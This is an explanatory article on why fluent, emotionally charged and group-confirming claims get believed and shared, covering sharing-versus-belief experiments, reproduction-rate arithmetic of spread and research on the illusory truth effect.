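# Why fluent, emotionally satisfying and group-confirming content spreads

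## Believing, sharing and spreading are three different things

Some claims are easier to believe than others, and some spread further. Whether a claim is true only partly explains either difference. Researchers, mostly in psychology, political science and the study of social networks, often focus on a few qualities of the claims themselves. One is processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to perceive, read or understand. Another is how strongly a claim stirs emotion, including moral outrage, the anger and disgust people feel at a perceived moral wrong. A third is whether a claim is group-confirming, meaning that it supports what one's own group believes, or makes the group look good or its rivals bad.

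These qualities can affect belief and sharing differently, so it helps to distinguish the outcomes. A truth judgement is a person's rating of how true or accurate a claim is. Sharing means passing a claim on to others, whether or not one believes it. Spread is the combined result of everyone's sharing, and it depends on audience size as well as the claim's appeal.

### One false headline

On 1 May 2018 the website Daily World Update published a story that Mexican authorities had raided a camp of migrants heading for the US border and arrested more than 500 who had suicide belts. The fact-checking site Snopes traced the story to that website alone and found it false. The site's disclaimer reads "Everything on this website is fiction." According to Media Bias/Fact Check's profile, *Daily World Update*, the site belongs to Christopher Blair, who runs a network of satire pages that mock conservatives,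 so the claim was first published by someone who did not believe it. The Star's *Master of false news gives right wing Americans headlines they believe* (2020) reported that his pages could draw millions of views and that at least some of the audience took the material for news.

A post first has to appear on a reader's screen, and the reader has to notice it. People can scroll past a post without taking it in. A reader who does notice it may or may not believe it, and may or may not share it.

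Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed about a thousand Americans 36 headlines taken from social media, half of them false. They randomly assigned each participant to judge whether the headlines were accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing them. Among Republicans, 15.7% of those judging accuracy rated the headline "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests" accurate, while 51.1% of those asked about sharing said they would consider sharing it. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar, so even if everyone who believed the headline was also willing to share it, about 35 in every 100 Republicans would have considered sharing a story they would not have called accurate.

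That headline is an extreme case. Across all the false headlines that suited the participant's own party, people rated 18.2% as accurate and would have considered sharing 37.4%, still about twice as many. The study measured intentions to share, and because it showed everyone the headlines, it cannot establish how many people would have noticed them in a busy feed.

People also often believe headlines they wouldn't share. In the same study, participants were 55.9 percentage points more likely to rate a headline as accurate if it was true than if it was false, but only 5.9 points more likely to say they would share it.

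People can share a story without opening it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and found that about 75% of forwarded links were shared without a click. Those users may well have believed the headline, but they had not read the article.

Belief and sharing are still connected. MIT Media Lab's *On social media platforms more sharing means less caring about accuracy* describes an experiment in which people who first had to say whether they would share a headline were 35% worse at telling truths from falsehoods. Asking about sharing impaired their judgement, which is a good reason to ask separate groups about accuracy and sharing, as Pennycook and colleagues did, and to be cautious about any survey that asks the same person both.

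### The arithmetic of spread

Whether a shared claim keeps going depends on a quantity that marketers and network researchers borrowed from the study of epidemics, the reproduction rate R:

R = people who see each share × the chance that each of them passes it on

R is the average number of new shares that each share produces. If 100 people see each share and 0.8% of them pass it on, R is 0.8. The first share then leads on average to 0.8 further shares, those lead to 0.64, and those to 0.51. Counting the first, the claim is shared an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 times before it dies out.

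If 1.2% of viewers pass it on, R is 1.2 and each round is larger than the one before. After ten rounds, there are about 6 times as many shares per round as at the start, and the running total is about 32. The sharing rates in the two cases differ by less than half a percentage point. This growth cannot last, because eventually most of the people who see the claim have already seen it.

These are averages, and single chains vary so much that a claim that barely spread may have had the same appeal as one that reached millions. At a sharing rate of 1.2%, there is a 30% chance that none of the first hundred viewers shares the claim. If viewers decide independently, a chain that starts from one share will die out about two times in three, even though R is above 1.

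The number of people a message starts with also matters. Watts and Peretti (2007), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, pointed out that a company, unlike a virus, can start with thousands of people at once. If N people start and R stays below 1, the total reached is about N ÷ (1 − R), so 10,000 people with an R of 0.5 become 20,000. A longer version with the same title, by Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016), gives figures from actual campaigns. A detergent promotion had an R of only 0.041, but because it started with 960,954 people, it gained another 40,679. An appeal for hurricane relief had an R of 0.769 and grew from 7,064 people to 30,608. R values for seven advertisements on the Huffington Post ranged from 0.508 to 0.972. None of the campaigns listed had an overall R above 1.

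The article promotes a marketing method. Its R values match those obtained by working backwards from the totals, so they describe the campaigns but don't test the formula. A constant R is also only a rough approximation. In the hurricane appeal, each round over the first five steps was between 0.68 and 0.99 times the size of the one before.

Assuming 100 viewers for every share is a bigger simplification. One post from an account with ten million followers can reach as many people as 100,000 ordinary shares. Messy Matters' *This Post Won't Go Viral* reports on six online settings in which researchers traced who had adopted something from whom. Only 1% to 4% of the resulting trees extended more than one step from their source, and only 1% to 6% of all adoptions occurred beyond that first step. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a simulation tool, summarises a study by Goel and colleagues of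 billions of events on Twitter, where content commonly became popular because accounts with large followings reshared it.

On 9 November 2025 President Trump posted a screenshot on Truth Social claiming that the government's cost-cutting office had stopped a yearly payment of $2.5 million to Barack Obama for "royalties linked to Obamacare". Tuquero (2025), in *Is Obama getting royalties from Obamacare?*, traced the claim to one of Blair's satirical articles and noted that variations had circulated for at least eight years. The joke reached its new audience because one very large account picked it up, and it did not need to become more appealing for that to happen.

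Sharing between ordinary people still matters, perhaps most for falsehoods. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook During the U.S. 2020 Election*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) examined about a billion Facebook posts that US adults had reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Most content other than misinformation spread mainly through Pages, which broadcast to many followers at once. Misinformation spread more slowly, through long chains of person-to-person sharing, but still reached millions. A small number of very active users did much of this sharing, which the simple formula doesn't show because it uses a single average chance of sharing.

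### Selection by sharing

Small differences in R compound. If 0.8% of viewers share a sober version of a story and 1.2% share an alarming one, and both versions start with the same number of shares and reach 100 viewers per share, then by the tenth round the alarming version is getting about 58 times as many shares as the sober one. This can happen without anyone planning it or preferring falsehood. Content spreads according to what makes people pass it on, and truth matters only as far as it affects that. This argument underlies much of the research on spread.

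A claim's accuracy does affect sharing somewhat. People may hold back claims they doubt, and they may lose standing if others correct them. In the headline experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, truth raised willingness to share by 5.9 percentage points, while agreement with the participant's politics raised it by 19.3, about three times as much.

Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, that people copy from one another. He argued that a meme can succeed because people readily copy it, whatever it does for them. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built mathematical models in which people's choice of what to adopt can depend on an idea's content, the success of the people who hold it and how many people hold it. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected to the comparison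 with genes because people seldom copy an idea exactly. They rebuild it from what they understood and remember, and they tend to change it in similar directions. His objection changes the account of how ideas spread more than the conclusion, since a story that drifts towards what people find memorable also drifts away from what its first teller knew.

On its own, the selection argument is close to a truism, because it amounts to the claim that what gets shared more gets shared more. It becomes informative only when someone measures which qualities make content more likely to be shared, by how much, and whether false claims have more of those qualities.

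The argument also applies to text that no person wrote. A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly calculating how probable each possible next word or part of a word is, given the text so far, and adding one. Developers first adjust the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts a vast body of writing. Then, in preference training, human raters score answers or choose between them, and developers train the model further to make the kinds of answer the raters favoured more likely. Here the raters' approval, rather than sharing, determines which kinds of text become more common, so the training favours accuracy only to the extent that raters notice and reward it.

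### How researchers measure these effects

To compare results from studies that used different scales, researchers often report a standardised effect size, written d or g. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, and g also corrects for small samples. Brashier and Marsh, in *Judging Truth*, cite a meta-analysis of more than 50 studies on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. It found a d of 0.39 to 0.49. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for a repeated statement is higher than 65% to 69% of the ratings for new ones, which is a clear difference but leaves a lot of overlap.

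For yes-or-no outcomes such as sharing, the usual measure is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For the caravan headline, 51.1% willing to share gives odds of 1.04 and 15.7% rating it accurate gives odds of 0.19, so the odds ratio is about 5.6, although the first percentage is only 3.3 times the second. When events are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages. An increase from 0.8% to 1.2% gives an odds ratio of 1.5, and in the worked example that increase was enough to make a claim grow instead of dying out.

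Someone who calls a false claim true may be bad at telling true from false, or may just say "true" a lot. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* describes four possible outcomes using terms from signal detection theory, a method for separating these two explanations. Calling a true claim true is a hit, and calling it false is a miss. Calling a false claim true is a false alarm, and calling it false is a correct rejection. The table shows three invented readers who each judge 100 true and 100 false claims.

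| Reader | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ (discernment) | c (general leaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Sceptical | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| Undiscerning | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.5 | 0 |

Discernment is the ability to rate true claims as truer than false ones. Its measure, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where hits are true claims judged true, false alarms are false claims judged true, and z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. The general leaning, c, is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. The trusting reader falls for twice as many falsehoods as the sceptical one, but the two are equally discerning. A warning that made the trusting reader as sceptical as the other would halve false alarms but also reduce hits by 20. If a study reported only belief in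 false claims, the warning would look like a complete success.

In experiments by Brashier and Marsh, participants leaned towards "true", rating unfamiliar, ambiguous claims on average 0.30 points above the middle of a six-point scale. Brashier and Marsh consider this a reasonable starting point, because most statements people meet in daily life are true. Papers use different signs for this leaning, which matters when comparing them. In *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, a negative c means a leaning towards "true", as in the table. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people, uses positive values for the same thing.

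## Why what is easy to process seems true

People tend to rate a statement as truer when it is easy to process, even when the ease has nothing to do with what the statement says. The usual explanation is that something makes the statement easier to read or understand, and the reader feels this ease, misjudges where it comes from, and takes it as a sign of truth. Researchers have good evidence that repeating a statement makes people read it faster and rate it as truer. They know less about how repetition leads to the higher ratings, and some think felt ease is only part of the explanation.

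### What makes a statement easy

In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked people to judge whether claims such as "Divorce is only found in technically advanced societies" were true. As Brashier and Marsh describe the experiment, participants saw some claims three times and others only at the final test, and the repeated ones seemed truer to them. In most later experiments, people read a list of statements just once, often while rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they judge the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. Researchers usually pick statements that few participants will know to be true or false.

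Even partial repetition can make a claim seem truer. In a 1985 experiment, people who had encountered only the topic of a hen's body temperature were later more inclined to believe that a hen's temperature is about 104°F.

Repetition is an imperfect test of whether ease alone makes statements seem true, because it also changes what people remember. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) instead showed people statements such as "The capital of Madagascar is Toamasina" (it is Antananarivo), some in colours that stood out from the background and others in colours that were hard to make out. The legible statements seemed truer. Print colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so this is a cleaner test of ease than repetition. But the result is less secure. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, describe the findings on visual contrast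 as mixed, whereas the effect of repetition has been found repeatedly.

Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people judged the rhyming saying "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more apt than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks", although the two mean nearly the same thing. Judging a saying apt is not quite the same as judging it true, since a saying can be apt without stating a fact that anyone could check.

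Photographs can also make a claim more believable without supporting it. Eryn Newman and colleagues (2012) showed people claims such as "The first windmills were built in Persia", half of them beside a picture. A picture of a windmill in a nondescript field is no evidence about Persia, but people were more likely to call the claim true when they saw it. In signal detection terms, the photographs shifted people's general bias towards answering "true". In other experiments, the shift lasted for days and about 90% of participants did not notice it.

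A picture makes a claim seem true only if it fits the claim. In a 2015 study by Newman and colleagues, a picture of a lizard beside a statement about the mercury in thermometers made people more likely to judge the statement false. One explanation is that a relevant picture makes the claim easier to imagine. Brashier and Marsh prefer the explanation that people have learned to expect what they see to be real, and that an obvious mismatch overrides this expectation. The photograph studies are therefore weaker evidence for the role of ease than the contrast studies, although the effect looks reliable.

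### From ease to "true"

Repetition speeds up processing. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, analysed response times with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches one of two limits, here "true" and "false". The model separates how fast the evidence builds up, any bias towards one answer, and the time people spend on other things such as reading. In the first experiment, with 75 people, repetition made the evidence build up faster, biased people towards "true" and shortened the time spent on other things. All three effects were weaker after a week than after ten minutes.

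In a second experiment, 81 people judged one-word answers to questions they had already seen. They again read the repeated questions faster and leaned towards "true", but when the researchers timed only the response to the answer, evidence did not build up faster. The quicker reading and the bias towards "true" are therefore better supported than the faster build-up of evidence.

Evidence that people feel something is easy, rather than just read it faster, is indirect, and much of it comes from faces. Easy processing slightly activates the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile. In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) recorded facial muscle activity while people judged new and repeated statements, and found that repetition produced emotional reactions that predicted truth judgements. This correlation does not show whether the feeling caused the judgement.

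In experiments by Alex Koch and Joseph Forgas (2012), people who had watched sad film clips judged claims in an easy-to-read font no truer than claims in a hard-to-read one, perhaps because a bad mood stopped them from relying on the feeling of ease. Pleasantness alone cannot explain why repetition makes claims seem truer. Christian Unkelbach and colleagues (2011) asked people to judge claims that the divorce rate in one part of Spain was lower, or higher, than in the rest of the country. Repetition made both the good news and the bad news seem truer, although people also judged the good news truer than the bad.

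*The Trajectory of Truth* sets out the argument that people wrongly attribute the ease that repetition produces to the accuracy of the content. If so, a repeated statement should gain less credibility when the repetition is conspicuous, because people can then see why the statement feels easy to process. People do discount ease that has an obvious cause when they judge how much they like something or how often they have met it.

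People generally know when they have seen a statement before, but they mostly still make the mistake of counting that in favour of its truth. In one study, participants recognised the statements they had seen before with over 90% accuracy. This illusory truth effect is largest when old and new statements appear side by side, where repetition is easiest to spot, and people still show it after researchers have explained it to them.

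People seem to learn to treat ease as a sign of truth, and the habit is often sensible. If researchers give people feedback in a task where the legible statements are usually false, people come to distrust legible statements. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found that people learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood less readily when it comes from repetition than when it comes from colour contrast. People who learned this from contrast did not apply it to repeated statements. If repetition and clear print worked through the same feeling of ease, the lesson should have carried over, so repetition probably has an effect that clear print does not.

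### Ease or links in memory

Referential theory, which Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed in 2017, offers an explanation for why repetition makes a statement seem truer. According to the theory, a statement seems truer when its words call up more things in the reader's memory and those things fit together better. Someone who reads that the first windmills were built in Persia forms a link between windmills and Persia, which makes the statement seem truer on a second reading.

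The two accounts are hard to separate because a statement whose parts are well linked in memory is also easier to read. But they make different predictions about how people judge the opposite of something they have read. Suppose someone reads "Crocodiles sleep with their eyes open" and later has to judge "Crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed". The ideas of crocodiles, sleep and eyes are fresh in memory, so the new sentence should be easy to process. If ease matters, it should seem truer than an unfamiliar claim. If coherence matters, it should seem less true, because it clashes with the link the reader formed from the first sentence.

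Teresa Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2015) ran this experiment with 58 people. Straight after the first list, people rated contradictions of its statements as less true than new statements, but a week later they rated them as truer. Brashier and Marsh attribute the later result to people forgetting the details of the original claim while still finding its key concepts easy to process.

Unkelbach and Rom found that their 89 participants responded faster to contradictions of earlier statements than to new statements, yet judged the contradictions less true. This is hard to explain if ease of processing alone makes statements seem true.

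Mikell and Powell (2025) noted in *Illusory implications* that Unkelbach and Rom had not warned participants that the first list might contain falsehoods, so people may have believed the claims because the experimenters presented them. Mikell and Powell gave the warning and used claims whose conflict was not obvious. One false claim was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, and the later test included the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. To see the conflict, a reader has to infer that Columbia had a crew and that they died.

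In all three experiments, reading the false claim made people less inclined to believe statements it contradicted and more inclined to believe statements it implied. This effect was clearest in the second experiment, in which 286 people had only rated how interesting the claims were. It measured 0.38 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.20 to 0.56), compared with 0.52 for ordinary repetition. The estimates from the other two experiments were less than half as large, and their intervals only just excluded zero.

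These results suggest that reading a claim can change what someone believes about the world, as well as making the claim feel familiar. They fit referential theory, but they also fit Daniel Gilbert's older proposal that people accept an idea as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. In one of his experiments, people learned invented word meanings, each followed by the tag "true" or "false". When a tone interrupted them just after the tag, they tended to misremember false meanings as true, but not true meanings as false.

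Print contrast poses a corresponding problem for referential theory. Clearer type adds no links in memory, so if it reliably made statements seem truer, the explanation would have to involve something like felt ease. This is why the mixed findings on contrast matter. The two accounts are compatible, and the crocodile experiment seems to involve both, with the links in memory fading before the feeling of ease does.

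### How large the repetition effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants, published between 1977 and 2025. After correcting for bias from small studies, it estimated an effect size (g) of 0.37, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.44, slightly less than the earlier meta-analysis of about 50 studies had found. It left out experiments that showed a statement several times before the test, so the estimate covers the effect of a single earlier exposure, not that of a slogan people have heard many times.

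The correction was necessary because smaller studies reported larger effects and few small studies found null or negative results, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) had already raised this concern in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. According to Ye and colleagues, that review found that 96% of studies reported statistically significant results, more than one would expect from small samples even if the effect is real. Henderson and colleagues had planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it because too many older papers left out the figures they needed.

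Ye and colleagues were also missing standard deviations, and had to estimate them for 136 of the 366 effects. The overall result ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on what they assumed about the missing values. To correct for bias, they modelled how effects grow with the square of a study's standard error and used the model's estimate for a study with a standard error of zero. This method becomes less accurate when effects vary widely, as they do here. The paper's variance estimates imply that roughly one in five of the underlying effects is zero or negative, though some of those come from conditions in which researchers told people that a statement was false.

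Much of the variation depends on what people read and what they were doing when they first read it.

| Condition | g | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| First exposure: passive reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| First exposure: unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
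| First exposure: judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| No cue about truth | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement is true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| Cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |

These averages do not adjust for other differences between the studies, but a model that did adjust for them pointed the same way.

Applying the trivia results to news will probably overstate the effect by more than half. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers often chose headlines without checking that they were ambiguous, and that the look of a social media post may make readers wary.

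Judging whether a statement is true when first seeing it removes most of the effect. In Mikell and Powell's first experiment, people who took a true-or-false quiz later rated its statements no truer than new ones. This protection seems to disappear after about two days, according to studies that Ye and colleagues cite, so prompts that ask people to think about accuracy may not help for long.

Cues that a statement is false reversed the usual effect of repetition on average, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Feedback at the end of the first list lowered the effect by 1.12, immediate feedback by 0.91, signs that the source was unreliable by 0.73, and phrases such as "it is unlikely that" by 0.57. Labels made no reliable difference (0.04, with an interval of −0.29 to 0.38). The paper reports these numbers as effect sizes, but they are consistent with its other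 estimates only if they are changes relative to giving no cue.

The result for labels rests on only five effects, and the wording may matter. In one study that Ye and colleagues discuss, a note saying that fact-checkers disputed a headline did little to reduce the effect, while a label reading "false" eliminated it.

General warnings that some of the statements were false did not detectably change the effect of repetition, with a g of 0.34 when researchers gave a warning at first exposure and 0.44 when they did not. In unpublished experiments cited by Brashier and Marsh, however, leaving out the warning doubled the effect. Repetition increased belief in true and false statements about equally. The effect did not decline steadily over time. It was 0.46 when the test followed immediately and 0.25 after more than a week, but the differences between delays were inconsistent once the researchers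 accounted for other differences between the studies.

### Does knowing better help?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition made statements seem truer even to participants who knew better. Researchers had long assumed that it affects only people who do not know the answer. The team concluded that people sometimes rely on how easy a statement is to process even when they have the relevant fact in memory, and called this knowledge neglect.

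Part of their argument came from comparing two models of how people decide. K is the chance that someone retrieves the relevant fact, F is the chance that they go by ease and say "true", and G is the chance that they say "true" when they are guessing. If people consult their knowledge first, the chance that they call a false statement true is

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If they go by ease first and consult their knowledge only when ease does not settle the matter, it is

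F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose people know the fact 80% of the time and answer "true" half the time when they guess, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. If people consult their knowledge first, belief in the falsehood rises from 11% to 13%. If they go by ease first, it rises from 19% to 37%. The models also differ on discernment, the gap between the shares of true and false statements that people call true. With knowledge first, the gap stays at 80 percentage points, so repetition only makes people say "true" more often. With ease first, it shrinks from 72 points to 56, so repetition makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood.

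*A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* reports that 39 people judged 176 statements, half of which they were likely to know, such as "The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Fazio and colleagues compared the models on these data and found that the ease-first model fitted better.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (December 2025) challenges the comparison. The original knowledge-first model assumed that people are as good at recognising a falsehood as a truth. Recognising a falsehood is probably harder, because the reader has to retrieve the correct fact and then notice that the statement conflicts with it. When the researchers allowed for this and reanalysed seven existing data sets, the two models did about equally well.

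They then ran an experiment to distinguish between the revised knowledge-first model and the ease-first model. They gave 198 people true statements, plausible falsehoods and obviously absurd falsehoods. The effect of repetition was a d of 0.37 for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the absurd ones. Only the revised knowledge-first model fitted this pattern.

A follow-up experiment with 126 students gave less clear results. Before each statement, the students read a hint that was either helpful or irrelevant. Helpful hints made them much better at telling true statements from false ones but did not change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, but neither fitted well by the usual statistical test.

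Schmidt and Heck ran three more experiments, in which they varied how many of the statements were true. Their results supported the idea that repetition reduces discernment, as it should if people use ease before knowledge. But they too could not rule out the knowledge-first model once they let knowledge differ between true and false statements. They also pointed out that F may not measure ease, since familiarity or coherence in memory would raise it in the same way. It is therefore unsettled whether people use ease or knowledge first. The experiments do show that knowledge gives incomplete protection, since even the absurd falsehoods seemed slightly more true when repeated.

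### Why claims of middling plausibility gain most

Repetition usually has its largest effect on claims that about half of people believe to begin with. Fazio, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook (2019) proposed that repetition makes every claim feel more plausible by the same amount, and that the differences arise when people turn this feeling into an answer of "true" or "false". This explanation is simpler than supposing that ease matters most when people are unsure.

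How plausible a claim feels varies from person to person and from moment to moment, roughly along a bell curve, and people call the claim "true" when that feeling passes some threshold. Repetition moves the whole curve a fixed distance towards "true". This changes many answers if the claim is moderately plausible, because the tallest part of the curve is at the threshold, but few if the claim is absurd or obvious, because only the thin tail is near it.

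*Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) tested the idea on two existing data sets. It compared the constant shift with three alternatives, in which repetition raises belief most for plausible claims, for implausible ones or for those in the middle. Assuming all four were equally likely beforehand, the constant shift had a probability of at least 98% in each data set. In the data set with the larger effect, the shift was about a third of a standard deviation. By that estimate, one repetition would raise belief in a middling claim from 50% to about 63%, in an implausible claim from 5% to about 9%, and in an obvious one from 95% to about 98%. In the other data set, the shift was smaller and repetition added only about 4 percentage points on average.

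A rise from 5% to 9% is small in percentage points, but it nearly doubles the number of believers, which could matter when a false claim reaches millions. But whether the effect counts as constant depends on the scale. Aktepe and Heck show that the shift would be uneven under a different conversion between felt plausibility and answers.

Their account also affects how to read the dispute over knowledge. If repetition adds a fixed amount to the plausibility of every claim, absurd claims will show a smaller effect simply because few answers are near the threshold. The small effect for absurd falsehoods in the 2025 experiment therefore does not by itself show that participants consulted their knowledge and ignored how easy the claims were to process. Knowledge may largely determine how plausible a claim seems at the start, with repetition then adding its usual amount.

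### Ease and sharing

A claim that seems truer may also spread more widely, but researchers have studied this much less. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that seeing false headlines repeatedly can make people more willing to share them on social media. Brashier and Marsh describe a 2019 study by Elise Fenn and colleagues in which irrelevant photographs made people more eager to share information, whether it was true or false.

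Both findings concern what people say they want to share, and belief may not fully explain them. A photograph, for instance, could make a post more attractive without making it more credible. If repetition does increase actual sharing, it can lead to still more sharing, because each share repeats the claim to some people who have already seen it.

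## When ease is good evidence and when it misleads

In most experiments on repetition, about half the statements are false, and the researchers repeat true and false ones equally often. Ease then carries no information about truth, so relying on it is a mistake. Outside the laboratory, statements that are easy to process may be more likely to be true. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argued that people are justified in treating ease as a sign of truth as long as most of the statements they have met are true.

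### What familiarity is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a claim is true once someone knows that it feels familiar:

P(true | familiar) = P(familiar | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(familiar | true) × P(true) + P(familiar | false) × P(false)]

Suppose that, before considering familiarity, a claim is as likely to be true as false, so P(true) = 0.5. If 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones feel familiar, then P(familiar | true) = 0.6, and a familiar claim is true with probability (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75. If falsehoods are repeated more, so that 30% of true claims and 60% of false ones feel familiar, the probability falls to (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.33, and familiarity is a reason for doubt.

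Reber and Unkelbach assumed instead that encountering a statement makes it equally easy to process whether it is true or false. The two percentages then cancel, and the probability that an easy statement is true equals the share of truths among the statements a person has encountered. This is a weaker defense of ease than it seems, because ease then doesn't help a person tell the true statements they have heard from the false ones. Trusting easy statements works only if nearly everything the person has heard can be trusted anyway.

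Their worked example has the same limitation. Unkelbach and Christoph Stahl had found in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* that students called about 59% of repeated statements true. Reber and Unkelbach rounded this to 60% and supposed that 90% of easy statements are true. People would then be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. Someone who called every easy statement true would be right 90% of the time. The people in the example say "true" equally often to true and false statements, so they aren't telling them apart. They are right more than half the time only because they tend to say "true" and most of the easy statements are true.

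Whether 58% is good enough depends on the standard. Reber and Unkelbach adapted theirs from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman required the process to produce a high proportion of true beliefs, while they accepted any proportion above chance.

One of their reviewers considered all possible statements, not only those a person has encountered. If one in 1,000 of these is true, and a third of the true ones feel easy but only one in 1,000 of the false ones do, a statement that feels easy has about a 25% chance of being true. Reber and Unkelbach replied that the question is what a person should make of statements they have already encountered. The example still shows that ease can be strong evidence for a claim without being enough to justify believing it, because ease raises the probability 250-fold and the statement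 is still more likely false than true.

Reber and Unkelbach acknowledged that nobody has measured what share of the statements people encounter are true. They argued that the share is probably high because speakers usually say what they believe, and cited a study that found errors in under 2% of the cancer information it checked on Wikipedia. But Wikipedia's accuracy is weak evidence for the accuracy of a social media feed.

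Reber and Unkelbach's better argument is that a fact has one true version and many possible false ones. Brashier and Marsh give the example of Argentina's capital, which people hear named as Buenos Aires more often than as La Paz, Lima or any other single wrong city. Suppose only 40% of statements about something are correct and the rest are spread evenly over ten different errors. People will still hear the truth nearly seven times as often as any one error, so familiarity can point to the truth even where most statements are false. But if all the errors agree, people hear the falsehood one and a half times as often as the truth. This can happen with a popular misconception, such as the belief that camels store water in their humps (they store fat). Advertisers and political campaigns with false slogans try to make it happen. Reber and Unkelbach treat marketing and campaigns as exceptions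 to their argument. They add that authoritarian governments suppress true statements so that people never become familiar with them.

### Many repeats, one source

Repetition is better evidence when it comes from people who found something out independently. Suppose a source is twice as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, one report makes the odds 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. Three sources that each checked for themselves make the odds 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. But if one source makes the claim three times, and would have repeated it whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 0.67. It also stays there if three websites copy one report, although a reader may take them for three sources. People repeated Blair's joke about Obama's royalties for years, but the repetition added no new reason to believe it.

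Repetition makes a sentence easier to read even if every repeat comes from the same person. When researchers showed people trivia statements as many as 27 times, ratings of truth kept rising, though by less with each repeat. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues (2007) found that people also thought an opinion was more widely shared when one member of a group repeated it, even when they knew that all the repeats came from that person.

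### Learning to distrust ease

If ease is a good cue to truth in some settings and a bad one in others, it matters whether people can adjust. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people take ease as a sign of truth because they have learned from experience that the two go together. To test this, he had participants judge whether obvious statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", were true or false, and told them each time whether they were right. For some participants, all the true statements were in faint colours, which are harder to read, and all the false ones were in strong colours. When they later judged difficult statements without feedback, they were more likely to call the faint ones true. People trained with the opposite pairing showed the usual tendency to call legible statements true.

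Unkelbach also found that the lesson carried over to repetition: people who had learned to distrust strong colours went on to judge new statements truer than repeated ones. In the later experiment by Silva and colleagues, participants also learned to distrust strong colours, but they still called about 74% of repeated statements true and 57% of new ones. The results may differ because Unkelbach varied only repetition in the final test, whereas Silva and colleagues varied repetition and colour together, which would have made the two kinds of ease easier to tell apart.

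Training with repetition itself did no better. In another group, every false training statement was a repeat and every true one was new, yet participants later called about 62% of repeated statements true, compared with 54% of new ones. Silva and colleagues suggest that a short training session cannot undo a link strengthened by a lifetime of experience. That is plausible, but the two groups had only 21 and 25 people.

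These experiments show that a single session can change how people interpret ease. This does not establish that the usual interpretation is learned, because training could also change an inborn one. The change may also be limited to the setting where people learned it. Reber and Unkelbach compare it to reading murder mysteries, where experienced readers know that the obvious suspect is never guilty.

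People can even take ease as a sign of both truth and fakeness. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition increases both the perceived truth and fakeness of information*, found that repetition made people more inclined to think both that a statement was true and that it had been used as fake news on social media. Those experiments had programming errors, but two corrected replications with 540 people gave the same results.

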